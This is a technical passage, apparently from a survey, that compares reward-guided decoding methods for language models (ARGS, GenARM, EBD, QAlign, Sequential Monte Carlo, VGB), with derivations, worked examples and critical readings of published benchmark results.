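| PARGS | 10 | 5.3× the operations for GPT-2 Large; 1.47× for a 7B model |
| GenARM | 1 | 7.28 seconds for 128 tokens with two 7B models |

GenARM needs only one pass because its reward model, like any language model, gives a probability to every token in the vocabulary at once. *Towards Cost-Effective Reward Guided Text Generation* also avoids separate passes by using a reward model that scores all candidate tokens in one call. But using one pass can save little time. On the same hardware, GenARM took 7.28 seconds and ARGS took 7.74, presumably because a graphics processor can score ten candidates as a batch. A single pass should save more time when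 many requests compete for the same processor.

A decoder can also estimate a candidate's value by letting the model continue from it. In Xu and colleagues' comparison, Transfer-Q did this with ten candidates, generating 20 further tokens for each, and took 130.53 seconds for the same 128 tokens. It still had to score unfinished text, because 20 tokens seldom complete a response, and it performed worse than GenARM.

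Best-of-N with N = 10 takes about ten times as much compute as generating a single response, whatever the size of the language model. Token-level guidance with a small reward model takes much less compute than this for a large language model, though the difference is less clear for a small one.

### Effects on toxicity and reward

Of the main experiments, only RAD's was on base models throughout. Deng and Raffel gave GPT-2 Large 10,000 prompts and sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each. They scored toxicity with Perspective, a separate online classifier. Without guidance, 25.7% of prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. With k = 20 and β = 100 the share fell to 0.5%, and fluency suffered only a little: perplexity, a measure of how surprising another language model finds the text, rose from 11.3 to 13.7. (A β of 100 is less extreme than it looks. These rewards lie between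 0 and 1, so a difference of 0.01 multiplies the odds by about 2.7.)

Guidance worked less well on LLaMA-65B, where the same settings cut the share from 21.5% to 8.1%. Deng and Raffel suggest this was partly because the reward model, which came from the GPT-2 family, divides text into tokens differently from LLaMA. An evaluator who used one token-level reward model on base models from several developers would face the same difficulty.

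The experiment shows that token scores can steer a base model, but toxicity is an easy case. A classifier can often recognise it from a few words, and a continuation is only 20 tokens long, so an early score is likely to hold for the whole text. A solution to a mathematics problem may run to hundreds of tokens, and its correctness can depend on a step that looks unremarkable when the model writes it.

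Other papers often use "base model" misleadingly, to mean whichever model receives the guidance. The main ARGS experiment used LLaMA-7B after fine-tuning on the preferred responses in HH-RLHF, a dataset of conversations in which people compared answers for helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward model, trained on the same dataset, picked the preferred response in 74.6% of validation pairs. GPT-4 compared answers from ARGS and greedy decoding on 300 prompts, and judged the ARGS answer at least as good in 64.3% of them.

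Khanov and colleagues also tried the original LLaMA-7B, without fine-tuning. Guidance raised its average reward from 3.98 under greedy decoding, the best unguided method, to 5.03. It raised the fine-tuned model's average from 5.73 to 6.87. The gains are nearly equal in points, at 1.05 and 1.14. As percentages they are about 26% and 20% (the paper's supplement gives 27% and 18%), but these mean little because rewards have no natural zero. Adding 10 to every score, for example, would shrink the first gain to about 7.5%. Fine-tuning alone raised the reward more than guidance alone did.

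The same reward model guided the decoding and graded the result. A higher average score therefore shows that the search found text the reward model scores highly, but that text may not be correct or even good. One guided response recommended leather gloves for winter and then praised them in seven consecutive sentences beginning "They are also".

Even by this measure, ARGS did not always succeed, as average reward rose with guidance strength up to a point and then fell. Under the exact target, average reward cannot fall as β increases, because its rate of change with β equals the variance of the reward, which is never negative. The decline therefore suggests that the token rule has departed from the target. Khanov and colleagues suspect that strong guidance favours tokens with an immediate reward at the expense of the response as a whole.

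*A Critical Look* scored PARGS's outputs with a different reward model from the one that guided decoding. On 100 Reddit summaries written by a fine-tuned GPT-2 Large, the average reward was −0.11 for ordinary sampling, 0.32 for Controlled Decoding, 1.57 for ARGS and 2.36 for PARGS. Training on partial responses clearly helped on this task. On HH-RLHF dialogues with a 7B model, ARGS averaged −0.97 and PARGS −0.88, but this difference is well within the noise. The paper calls the 7B model Llama-2-7B, but its training details link to the fine-tuned LLaMA-7B from ARGS.

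In its main comparison, GenARM guided the same fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on 300 HH-RLHF prompts. GPT-4 preferred GenARM to ARGS in 65.3% of cases and ARGS in 26.4%, with ties in the rest. Against a version of the model trained directly on the preference data, GenARM won 48.0% and lost 45.1%, so guidance roughly matched training. In another experiment, a 7B reward model guided Tulu2-70B, which had already been trained on example answers. On a test of open-ended instructions, this recovered more than 70% of the improvement that preference training gives the 70B model. Xu and colleagues leave mathematics and coding to future work.

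Work in 2026 has continued to focus on preferences. *UniARM* (2026) trains a single GenARM-style reward model for several preferences, so that a user can adjust the balance between, say, helpfulness and harmlessness. *LLMdoctor* (2026) derives token-level signals from variants of the frozen model and uses them to train a smaller model that guides the frozen one. Chittepu and colleagues keep the existing decoders but subtract a penalty for harm from the reward, and they calibrate the size of the penalty on a small set of prompts.

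### Capability benchmarks

None of these experiments tests a guided base model on knowledge or reasoning. *A Critical Look* comes closest, with English-to-German translation. It used Gemma-2b, apparently the pre-trained version, and measured quality with BLEU, which counts overlap with a reference translation. Greedy decoding scored 31.7, ARGS 29.4 and PARGS with greedy selection 33.2. Each score has an uncertainty of about 3.5 points, so the results don't establish that either method changed translation quality.

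*Gradient-Guided Reward Optimization for Inference-time Alignment* (Lin and Zhang, 2026) reports larger effects, but for a post-trained model, LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct. ARGS raised the model's accuracy from 84.0% to 92.0% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, and from 44.1% to 51.4% on MMLU-Pro, a harder test across many subjects. Both gains are several times the variation between four runs with different random seeds. So a reward model trained on finished responses can help with benchmark questions, despite the theoretical defect. Multiple-choice questions may suit the method because the answer letter often comes at the end, when the response is nearly complete and resembles those the reward model was trained on. The model also already answered in a usable form, so these gains don't show whether token-level guidance could get a base model to answer a question instead of continuing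 it.

Lin and Zhang's own method intervenes only where the language model is uncertain. It measures the entropy of the next-token distribution, which is high when many tokens are about equally likely. When the entropy exceeds a threshold, the method uses the gradient of the reward to choose a token that should raise the score, inserts it, and lets the model continue to the next uncertain point. It repeats this a few times for each stretch of text and keeps the version with the highest reward. Because it uses the gradient, it can insert a token that the language model would rarely propose, which a top-k rule cannot do. A related method, Nudging, inserts tokens from a small post-trained model at uncertain points and needs no reward model.

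Best-of-N, which scores only finished responses, is a strong competitor to all of these methods. In Lin and Zhang's tests, it reached 92.8% on ARC-Challenge and 52.5% on MMLU-Pro, about the same as ARGS, but it had to generate 64 responses to do so. In *A Critical Look*, GPT-4 preferred Best-of-10 to PARGS on two of three tasks, and Chittepu and colleagues found that Best-of-N gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness among the methods that leave the model frozen. GenARM, however, beat Best-of-16 at every model size Xu and colleagues tried. Best-of-N has an advantage because the reward model was trained to judge finished responses. A token-level decoder has to act on a score for every fragment, and any token chosen because of a misleading score stays in the response.

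## Regenerating part of a response and accepting or rejecting it

Token-level methods have to score unfinished text. Best-of-N and EBD avoid this by scoring only finished responses. Best-of-N samples its responses independently. EBD starts with a small Best-of-N, then repeatedly regenerates the end of the highest-scoring response, deciding each time whether to keep the new version.

### Best-of-N

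Best-of-N generates N independent responses, in parallel if desired, and keeps the highest-scoring one. Its weakness is that it starts every response from scratch. If the base model gives a good response 2% of the time, Best-of-N needs 35 samples for an even chance of getting one. When it rejects a response whose only mistake is in the last line, it also discards the correct lines before it.

Because a larger N gives the reward more influence, Faria and Smith can work out a rough conversion between N and β. If the rewards of the base model's responses follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, the typical reward under Best-of-N matches that of a reward-tilted distribution with

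$$\beta\approx\frac{1}{\sigma}\left(\sqrt{2\ln N}-\frac{\ln\ln N+\ln 4\pi}{2\sqrt{2\ln N}}\right)$$

With rewards measured in standard deviations (σ = 1), N = 1,024 corresponds to β ≈ 3.1 and N = 4,000 to β ≈ 3.5. The match is approximate because rewards vary less under Best-of-N than under the tilted distribution.

### The EBD algorithm

With the default settings of Wang and colleagues, EBD works as follows:

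1. Sample four responses from the base model at temperature 1 and score each with the reward model.
2. Compute the mean μ and standard deviation σ of the four rewards. From here on, the score of any response is its standardised reward, S(y) = (R(y) − μ)/σ, with μ and σ fixed.
3. Make the best of the four the current response.
4. Divide the current response into 12 blocks, pick a block boundary at random, and delete everything after it.
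5. Let the base model continue from the remaining text until it stops or the response reaches 3,072 tokens.
6. Score the complete new response and accept it with probability

$$\alpha=\min\left(1,\;e^{\beta\,(S(y')-S(y))}\right),\qquad \beta=3.5$$

7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 until there have been twelve rounds, then return the current response.

Here $y$ is the current response and $y'$ the proposed one. EBD always accepts a proposal that scores at least as high as the current response, and sometimes accepts one that scores lower.

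Suppose the four initial rewards are 1, 3, 3 and 9. Their mean is 4 and their standard deviation is 3 (dividing by four), so the best response starts with a standardised score of 1.67. A rewrite with a reward of 8.4 scores 0.2 lower, and EBD accepts it with probability e^(−0.7), about 50%. A rewrite with a reward of 6 scores 1 lower, and EBD accepts it with probability e^(−3.5), about 3%. EBD returns the last response rather than the best one, so the final reward can be slightly lower than an earlier one.

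The base model samples every token from its unaltered probabilities, and the reward model scores only complete responses. EBD can therefore use an ordinary outcome reward model without modification. The reward model can also come from a different family with a different tokeniser, a mismatch that seemed to cause problems for token-level guidance in Deng and Raffel's experiments. Direct decoding could also have produced any text that EBD returns, though perhaps very rarely.

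If all responses had the same length, EBD's four initial samples and twelve partial rewrites would take about as many tokens as ten or eleven full responses. Best-of-16 would score the same number of responses but generate all sixteen in full. However, EBD can't generate its rewrites in parallel, because each one depends on whether the previous one was accepted.

Wang and colleagues also varied β, the number of rounds and the number of candidates. The highest accuracy they report for any value of β or number of rounds is 79.2%, compared with 81.4% for 25 candidates, the most they tried. "Candidates" seems to mean the initial responses. If so, a larger Best-of-N at the start helped more than any change they made to β or the number of rounds.

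### Why the base model's probabilities cancel

The acceptance rule comes from the Metropolis–Hastings method. For a sampler to leave the target distribution π unchanged, it is enough that moves from $y$ to $y'$ are as frequent as moves back when the responses already follow π. If $q(y'\mid y)$ is the probability of proposing $y'$ from $y$, this rule achieves the balance:

$$\alpha=\min\left(1,\;\frac{\pi(y')\,q(y\mid y')}{\pi(y)\,q(y'\mid y)}\right)$$

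Write the current response as a kept part $a$ followed by an old ending $b$, and the proposal as $a$ followed by a new ending $b'$. Both responses share the probability of $a$ and the constant Z, so these cancel from the ratio of target probabilities:

$$\frac{\pi(y')}{\pi(y)}=\frac{p(b'\mid a)}{p(b\mid a)}\;e^{\beta(S(y')-S(y))}$$

To make the proposal, the sampler picks the cut $c$ with probability $P(c\mid y)$, and the base model then writes $b'$ with probability $p(b'\mid a)$. The reverse move needs the same cut in $y'$ and then the old ending:

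$$\frac{q(y\mid y')}{q(y'\mid y)}=\frac{P(c\mid y')}{P(c\mid y)}\cdot\frac{p(b\mid a)}{p(b'\mid a)}$$

In the product of the two ratios, the base model's probabilities cancel:

$$\frac{\pi(y')\,q(y\mid y')}{\pi(y)\,q(y'\mid y)}=\frac{P(c\mid y')}{P(c\mid y)}\;e^{\beta(S(y')-S(y))}$$

If the cut is equally likely in both responses, acceptance depends only on the difference in reward, which gives EBD's rule. Wang and colleagues call this result proposal-prior cancellation. The base model's probabilities still affect the outcome because they determine how often each ending is proposed. If one ending is ten times as probable as another under the base model, the sampler proposes it ten times as often, so including that factor in the acceptance rule would count it twice.

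Because of the cancellation, the sampler never has to compute the probability of a response. Each round requires generating one new ending and running the reward model once. Faria and Smith point out that the method would even work on a closed model, provided its interface can continue a given piece of text.

The sampler's target distribution depends on the settings used to generate the endings. At temperature 1, the target is a reward-tilted version of the base model, apart from the effect of the length limit. If an evaluator generated the endings at temperature 0.5 and kept the same acceptance rule, the target would be a reward-tilted version of the sharpened model.

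### QUEST and QAlign

*QUEST* (Faria, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced this sampler before EBD, for machine translation, with an automatic estimate of translation quality as the reward. Earlier Metropolis–Hastings samplers for text changed one word at a time. The QUEST team generated 25,000 proposals with each method for one example sentence. One-word changes almost always lowered the estimated quality, while about half of the regenerated endings raised it.

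QUEST's main version weights translations by estimated quality alone, with no term for the language model's probability. The paper also derives the acceptance rule for the reward-tilted distribution, including the cancellation, and finds that the two target distributions give translations of similar quality. Faria and Smith (2025) named the reward-tilted version QAlign and used it with general reward models on benchmark questions.

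EBD uses the same proposal and nearly the same acceptance rule. Wang and colleagues cite several other Metropolis–Hastings samplers for text but not QUEST or QAlign, and they present the cancellation as their own result. EBD adds the application to evaluating base models, the selected starting response, the standardised rewards and the division into blocks.

Other fields also use this move. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) identifies it as a form of transition path sampling, which physicists developed to simulate the paths of changing systems. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) uses it to make a model's output follow a grammar.

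### The missing length correction

QAlign's acceptance rule has a factor that EBD's does not:

$$\alpha=\min\left(1,\;\frac{|y|}{|y'|}\;e^{\beta\,(S(y')-S(y))}\right)$$

The vertical bars denote length in tokens. QAlign picks the cut uniformly from the tokens of the current response, so $P(c\mid y)=1/|y|$. If regenerating from token 50 turns a 100-token response into one of 400 tokens, the sampler had a 1 in 100 chance of choosing that cut, but would have a 1 in 400 chance of choosing it again to return to the original response. The rule therefore multiplies the acceptance ratio by ¼.

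Leaving the factor out would bias QAlign towards long responses. The balance condition implies that the sampler would then converge to the target distribution multiplied by length, so if two responses were equally likely under the target and one was twice as long, the longer one would appear twice as often. At β = 3.5, doubling a response's length would raise its probability by the same amount as adding 0.2 standard deviations to its reward.

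EBD's cuts also depend on length. Its pseudocode divides the *current response* into 12 blocks, so a 120-token response has boundaries every 10 tokens and a 240-token response has them every 20. If a cut at token 10 turns the shorter response into the longer one, the same cut can't reverse the move, because the longer response has no boundary there. $P(c\mid y')$ is then zero, and the exact rule would reject the proposal whatever its reward. A cut at token 20 can be reversed, because both responses have that boundary and EBD chooses it with the same probability in each. Multiplying by QAlign's length ratio would therefore not fix EBD's rule.

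Wang and colleagues state the condition correctly. They say the cut is chosen independently of the response, and that if it depended on the response, the rule would have to include the probabilities of choosing it. But the pseudocode doesn't meet the condition. This is an inference from comparing the two papers' derivations and doesn't appear in either paper. The code used in the experiments may also differ from the pseudocode.

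The cancellation would be exact if the possible cuts were at fixed positions, such as every 256 tokens up to the limit of 3,072, and a cut beyond the end left the response unchanged. But this would make EBD inefficient for short answers, because a 200-token response would change in only one round out of twelve on average, and that round would regenerate it from the first token.

When cuts are chosen uniformly, their probabilities also cancel in the acceptance rule if the two responses have the same length. Karan and Du (2025) use uniform cuts in *Reasoning with Sampling*. Their sampler has no reward model and grows a response in stages, comparing only texts of equal length within each stage. In a later paper with the same title, Zhou, Mehrotra and Liu (2026) choose cuts according to the text, so their acceptance rule keeps the cut probabilities.

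The effect on EBD's scores is hard to predict. Averaged over nearby positions, block boundaries are spread over a response much like uniform cuts, so the bias probably also favours longer responses by a similar amount. It would matter most when lengths differ greatly. In one of the paper's examples, direct decoding with Llama-3-8B produced 1,701 tokens, while EBD's final answer had 200. If the bias is proportional to length, it would favour the longer response by about 0.6 standard deviations of reward.

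### How close twelve rounds come to the target

Even with an exact acceptance rule, Metropolis–Hastings guarantees the target distribution only in the long run. In the three-response example with β = 3, the target gives the right answer 52% of the time. A sampler that starts from the best of four responses and regenerates the whole response in each of twelve rounds would end on the right answer only 24% of the time, and it would need nearly 80 rounds to reach 50%. If half of the rounds kept the first word and regenerated only the rest, twelve rounds would reach 28%, the same as Best-of-16.

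Researchers who need samples from the target distribution itself run much longer chains. Dorman and colleagues tilted the output of an 8-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, and sampled texts of 100 tokens. They ran 40,000 steps at each guidance strength, discarded the first tenth, and dropped any setting whose chains failed a convergence test. They were estimating the probabilities of very rare texts, which is more demanding than answering a benchmark question, but the difference from twelve steps is still large.

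Longer responses make convergence harder. Karan and Du warn that Metropolis–Hastings can take exponentially many steps to converge with a poor starting point or proposal, and that long token sequences make this worse. Zhou and colleagues study a simplified model in which a response contains a few decisions and the rest follows from them. They prove that when cut points are chosen uniformly, the number of steps must grow at least in proportion to the length of the response divided by the position of the first decision. A 1,000-token solution that commits to an approach at token 20 would need on the order of 50 steps.

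Early decisions may be especially important for base models, because their first few words often determine whether they answer at all. It is unclear from the pseudocode whether EBD counts the start of the response as a block boundary. If it does, each round has a 1 in 12 chance of rewriting the opening, and about 35% of runs never rewrite it. If it doesn't, the opening always comes from one of the four initial responses.

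A rewrite of the opening is also unlikely to be accepted once the current response is good. Faria and colleagues found that as guidance grew stronger, accepted rewrites started later in the sentence. Starting early replaces most of a good translation with a new sample, which is usually worse. They suggest running several chains in parallel to explore more openings.

Zhou and colleagues instead choose better places to cut, favouring tokens where the model's uncertainty has just increased. To test this, they regenerated solutions to Math500 problems 16 times from each of several positions. The number of different final answers was 63% of the number of attempts at positions where uncertainty had risen most, compared with 47% where it had risen least. If EBD adopted this way of choosing cuts, it would need the correction for cut probabilities.

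The 30 worked examples that Wang and colleagues publish suggest that EBD accepts few of its proposed rewrites. In 18 examples, it accepted at most 20% of them, or about two in twelve. (The listed rates are all multiples of 10%, so they are either rounded or come from runs of ten rounds.) In two examples it accepted none, so the output was the best of the four initial responses.

One of those two was Qwen3-8B-Base's answer to the stereoisomer question, so EBD's success on this question came entirely from Best-of-4. The response the reward model picked gives the right number, 16, but its reasoning is faulty because it counts four stereocentres in a molecule that has two.

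Estimating the standard deviation from four samples also makes the guidance strength noisy. If rewards are normally distributed, the estimate lies between 0.23 and 1.53 times the true value in 95% of cases. EBD's β of 3.5 could therefore be anywhere from about 2.3 to 15 relative to the true standard deviation. Two runs on the same question would also have different targets, so they would not agree even after unlimited rounds.

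One published example has a standardised score of 7.3. No response in a group of four can score above 1.73 within that group, so a later rewrite must have earned a reward far above the initial range. Faria and Smith offer a possible explanation. In the prompts they examined, the rewards formed two separate clusters, perhaps because preference training pushes good and bad responses apart. If all four initial responses fall in the lower cluster, their standard deviation reflects only the spread within that cluster, so a rewrite in the upper cluster gets a very high standardised score. The sampler would then almost never accept a move back to the lower cluster.

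The short run also limits how far EBD departs from the base model. By Faria and Smith's conversion, β = 3.5 is as strong as Best-of-4,000, but EBD scores only 16 responses per question. More rounds would probably move its output further towards high rewards, so the guidance strength effectively depends on the number of rounds as well as on β.

### QAlign on post-trained models

The best evidence for this kind of sampler comes from much longer runs than EBD's, on models that could already follow instructions. Faria and Smith applied QAlign to TÜLU3-8B-SFT, a model fine-tuned on example answers, using a general reward model from the same developers. They set β so that the sampler accepted about half of its proposals on grade-school maths problems, and kept that value for every benchmark. They gave each method 1,024 samples per question.

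QAlign takes a majority vote over the final answers of all the responses in the chain, rather than returning the last response. The comparison included an ordinary majority vote over independent samples, which uses no reward model, and a weighted vote in which each independent sample counts in proportion to its exponentiated reward. IFEval, a test of following instructions, has no short answers to count, so there the voting methods returned the response most similar to the others.

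| Method | Math500 | GSM8K (grade-school maths) | TruthfulQA (misleading questions) | MMLU-Redux (knowledge) | IFEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best-of-N | 31.6 | 74.3 | 45.3 | 57.1 | 59.3 |
| Majority vote | 49.4 | 86.3 | 43.7 | 59.4 | 72.6 |
| Weighted vote | 53.0 | 85.2 | 46.1 | 62.2 | 49.5 |
| QAlign | 58.0 | 87.8 | 51.5 | 62.5 | 75.4 |
| Majority vote, preference-trained model | 55.8 | 87.9 | 45.4 | 62.7 | 76.2 |

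QAlign did best on all five benchmarks among the methods applied to TÜLU3-8B-SFT. The last row uses a version of the same model that its developers had trained further on 271,000 preference pairs. QAlign clearly beat this version on Math500 and TruthfulQA and fell slightly behind on the other three. Sampling from the frozen model therefore roughly matched preference training, but required 1,024 samples per question.

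Best-of-N became less accurate as the number of samples grew. With Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and a reward model trained specifically on maths problems, this happened later. Best-of-N was ahead of QAlign for a while, but its error rate on GSM8K eventually rose, while QAlign's kept falling up to 4,096 samples. Faria and Smith attribute this to Best-of-N's lack of a fixed target, which lets it drift towards responses that the reward model scores too highly.

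But voting accounts for much of the difference. On Math500, a plain majority vote, with no reward model, beat Best-of-N by 17.8 points. The weighted vote is a fairer comparison for the sampler because it uses the same reward model and has the same target, but with independent samples. QAlign beat it by 5.0 points on Math500, 5.4 on TruthfulQA and 2.6 on GSM8K, but only 0.3 on MMLU-Redux.

EBD returns a single response after twelve rounds, without QAlign's long chain or vote, so it may not share QAlign's resistance to an imperfect reward model. The experiments with TÜLU3-8B-SFT also don't test whether regenerating endings can get a base model to recognise a question and answer it, because TÜLU3-8B-SFT could already do so.

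## Guiding several partial responses in parallel

EBD improves one response at a time, and each rewrite can begin only after the decision on the previous one. Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) extends several partial responses, called particles, in parallel. After each block of tokens, it scores all the particles, copies those with high weight and drops those with low weight. Engineers have long used this method, which they call particle filtering, for tasks such as locating a robot. *Rollout Roulette* (2025) applied it to reasoning by language models, using a process reward model to score the particles.

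### One round with four responses

Suppose the question is "What is 15% of 80?" and the base model has written one short block for each of four responses. A reward model scores the text so far, and the scores give these weights:

| Partial response after block 1 | Weight | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "15% is 0.15, so" | 7 | 70% |
| "Also, find 20% of 90." | 1 | 10% |
| "80 ÷ 15 is about" | 1 | 10% |
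| "10% of 80 is 8, and" | 1 | 10% |

The effective sample size measures how evenly the weight is spread. If $\bar w_i$ is the share of response $i$,

$$\mathrm{ESS}=\frac{1}{\sum_i \bar w_i^{\,2}}$$

This is 4 when all four shares are equal and 1 when one response has all the weight. Here it is 1/(0.49 + 0.01 + 0.01 + 0.01) = 1.92.

Suppose the program resamples whenever the effective sample size falls below 2. It then draws four times from the table, with replacement, in proportion to the shares. Say it draws the first response three times and the third once. The four survivors restart with equal weights, because the number of copies now carries the information that the weights did. The base model samples a separate second block for each of them, so the three copies diverge:

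| Partial response after block 2 | Weight | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "15% is 0.15, so 0.15 × 80 = 12." | 5 | 50% |
| "15% is 0.15, so 0.15 × 80 = 1.2." | 1 | 10% |
| "15% is 0.15, so we multiply 80 by 0.15." | 3 | 30% |
| "80 ÷ 15 is about 5.3." | 1 | 10% |

The effective sample size is now 2.78, so the program keeps all four responses and multiplies their weights by those from the next block. When the responses are complete, it draws one with probability proportional to its weight. If the product of each response's block weights is proportional to its exponentiated reward, the distribution of the drawn response approaches the reward-tilted distribution as the number of parallel responses grows.

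### Looking ahead before dropping a response

In the example, the partial response "10% of 80 is 8, and" was lost even though it was a good start. With a 10% share and four draws, it had a 66% chance of being lost, and no later reward could bring it back.

The ideal weight for a new block is the factor by which it changes the value function, $\psi(y_{\le t})/\psi(y_{<t})$, as in the exact next-token rule. Suppose only a correct final answer earns a reward, and the base model reaches a correct answer 40% of the time from "15% is 0.15, so" and 80% of the time from "10% of 80 is 8, and". The second opening should then have twice the weight of the first, but the reward model gave it a seventh of the first's weight.

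Lookahead estimates the value by having the base model write a few trial continuations, averaging their scores and then discarding the text. With two continuations from each opening, it would rank these two openings correctly 65% of the time, tie them 27% of the time and reverse them 8% of the time. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues prove that the exact lookahead weight has the smallest mean squared error of any weight computed from the text so far. Estimating it from $J$ continuations adds an error proportional to $1/J$.

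Process reward models misjudge unfinished responses. Giannone, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling*, took partial solutions of 1,000 tokens to 128 Math500 problems and estimated from sampled completions how often each would end correctly. The reward model's scores were consistently too high. Early scores also differed a lot between responses, so a few particles received most of the weight before there was much evidence about any of them. A uniform excess would not have caused this, because it cancels when the weights are normalized. Runs with a higher effective sample size tended to be more accurate.

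The remedy flattens the weights when the effective sample size drops, and an optional addition looks one step ahead. On 128 Math500 problems, flattening alone raised Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy from 60.2% to 66.4%, about eight more problems, but the 7B version solved only one more. These are post-trained models, so the results concern the search rather than whether a model answers at all.

### The "Sampling for Quality" algorithm

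The method that Markovic-Voronov and colleagues at LinkedIn published in April 2026 combines SMC, lookahead and Metropolis–Hastings:

1. Extend each of 16 partial responses by one block, sampled at temperature 0.25. A block has 512 tokens for mathematics and science questions and 64 for code.
2. Multiply the weight of each response by the reward for its new block.
3. Compute the effective sample size. If it is below a threshold, draw 16 responses in proportion to their weights and make the weights equal again.
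4. Among the duplicates this creates, find those with a low reward. For each one, sample a replacement for its latest block, then write two trial continuations from the old version and two from the new.
5. Accept or reject the replacement with a Metropolis–Hastings rule that includes the lookahead estimates. Try this twice for each low-reward duplicate.
6. Repeat from step 1 until the responses end or reach 3,072 tokens, which is 6 blocks for mathematics and 48 for code.

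Lookahead affects only the repair in steps 4 and 5. The weights in step 2 still depend on the text so far, so step 3 can discard a promising response, as in the example. The LinkedIn team chose this division because lookahead for every particle after every block would take far more computation.

The theoretical drawback of this choice is that the weights and the repair step have different target distributions. The weights use a target built from the model's token probabilities at temperature 0.25, while the repair step uses one built from the probability of the whole response raised to the fourth power. The combined procedure therefore has no single target that it would approach with more particles, and it is better described as a search guided by two related objectives. Both targets also differ from the plain reward-tilted base model, because they sharpen the base model even before the reward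 is applied.

### Scores on three frozen 7B models

The table gives single-response accuracy for Qwen2.5-7B, in percent. HumanEval has 164 handwritten programming problems, and "GPQA" here means its 198-question Diamond subset. GRPO is a reinforcement-learning method, applied here to the MATH dataset's training problems.

| Method | Math500 | HumanEval | GPQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary sampling | 49.8 | 32.9 | 27.8 |
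| Sampling at temperature 0.25 | 62.8 | 52.4 | 30.3 |
| SMC with reward weights only | 71.0 | 78.7 | 32.3 |
| SMC with lookahead and repair | 79.0 | 87.8 | 38.4 |
| GRPO (changes the weights) | 74.0 | 56.1 | 35.4 |

(The abstract gives 78.4% for Math500, a difference of three problems from the table's 79.0%.)

Much of the gain over ordinary sampling does not require a reward model. Lowering the temperature alone adds 13.0 of the 29.2 points on Math500 and 19.5 of the 54.9 on HumanEval. The ordinary-sampling score on Math500 is also uncertain, since Zhou and colleagues measured only 35.9% with the same model.

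Adding lookahead and repair together raises scores by another 8.0 points on Math500, 9.1 on HumanEval and 6.1 on GPQA. Markovic-Voronov and colleagues credit lookahead, but their comparison removes both components at once. Repair without lookahead would still replace poor duplicates with fresh text and use more computation, so it might account for part of the gain. On GPQA the difference is 12 questions, and each score has a standard error of about 3.4 points. Ordinary sampling on GPQA scores barely above the 25% expected from guessing.

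The results for the other two models follow a similar pattern, with exceptions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 78.2% on Math500, just behind GRPO's 78.5%, and 85.4% on HumanEval. DeepSeek-Math-7B scored 60.4% on Math500 and 78.1% on HumanEval. On GPQA, however, it scored 42.4% with the full method and 43.0% with a low temperature alone.

The paper's results table also includes Best-of-N, which scores 65.0%, 60.9% and 28.2% with Qwen2.5-7B. This is a weak comparison because the baseline ranks responses by their likelihood under the base model instead of by reward. The figures come from *Scalable Power Sampling* (2026), where that choice made sense because the study was about sampling without a reward model. They don't show whether SMC uses a reward model better than generating 16 responses and selecting one with the same reward model.

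In *Reject, Resample, Repeat*, Golowich, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared SMC using 32 particles with reward-ranked Best-of-32, for a small post-trained Qwen2.5 model guided by a 7B process reward model. They ran both methods a hundred times on every Math500 problem, and SMC was at least as accurate on the vast majority of problems. This is good evidence for intermediate resampling in mathematics, though it comes from a model that already follows instructions.

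### When the reward is a unit test

For mathematics and science, trained process reward models supply the rewards, and the benchmark compares the final answer with a key. For HumanEval, the reward comes from running unit tests on the generated code, with a five-second limit, plus a smaller reward for valid syntax. HumanEval also scores each program by running unit tests. According to Karan and Du, each problem has an average of 7.7 tests, and a program must pass all of them.

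Markovic-Voronov and colleagues do not state whether the tests that guide the search also score the result. The two sets could differ, for instance if the team wrote the guiding tests from examples in the problem statements. The paper lists no code repository where a reader could check. Its pseudocode returns the full set of weighted responses and does not show how the team chose which one to score.

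If the search uses the same tests that mark the final answer, the HumanEval figure is pass@1 only in that one program is submitted. Pass@1 is normally the chance that a model's single attempt is correct, but here it would be the chance that a search finds a passing program with the marking tests available, which is much closer to pass@k. For example, a model that solves a problem in 10% of attempts would submit a correct program 81% of the time if it could make 16 independent attempts and use the marking tests to choose among them. The 87.8% would then not be comparable with GRPO's 56.1% or the 75.6% from *Scalable Power Sampling*, because neither method had tests to consult when answering.

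The paper's experiment with larger budgets does not settle the matter. On 82 HumanEval problems, likelihood-ranked Best-of-N and SMC with reward weights alone both stopped improving after 16 samples, at 73%. The full method reached 94% using about 144,000 tokens per problem, equivalent to 47 maximum-length responses. Either an efficient search guided by separate tests or repeated attempts checked against the marking tests could produce this curve. Until someone establishes which tests supplied the reward, the Math500 results are better evidence for the method.

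### How small errors grow, and how backtracking limits them

A value function that is nearly right at every step can still produce outputs far from the target distribution. Rohatgi and colleagues show this with strings of the letters a, b and c. The base model picks each letter with equal probability, and a string earns a reward of 1 if it contains no c and 0 otherwise. The letters a and b are therefore equally common in the target distribution.

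Suppose the value function is exact except that it is 10% too high whenever the latest letter is *a*. Token-by-token guidance then picks *a* 52.4% of the time. In a string of 100 letters, this adds 2.4 *a*'s on average, about half the standard deviation of the count. In a string of 10,000, it adds 238, nearly five standard deviations, and the distribution of generated strings barely overlaps the target distribution. In another of the paper's examples, the value function reflects the quality of each token one step late. A decoder that only moves forward then gets no guidance, because each token is already fixed by the time the score reflects its quality.

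Their algorithm, VGB, can delete tokens as well as add them. From a partial response, it chooses between these moves:

- add token $y_{h+1}$, with weight $p(y_{h+1}\mid y_{\le h})\,\hat\psi(y_{\le h+1})$
- delete the latest token, with weight $\hat\psi(y_{\le h})$

Here $\hat\psi$ is the imperfect value function. At each step the algorithm also has a 50% chance of staying where it is, to ensure convergence. If $\hat\psi$ overrates a token, the walk is too likely to add it, but also more likely to delete it afterward. In the example, both weights are 10% too high for an "a", and the errors cancel over a long walk. If complete responses receive exact scores and the other estimates stay within a constant factor of the true values, the distribution of complete responses that VGB returns approaches the target distribution.

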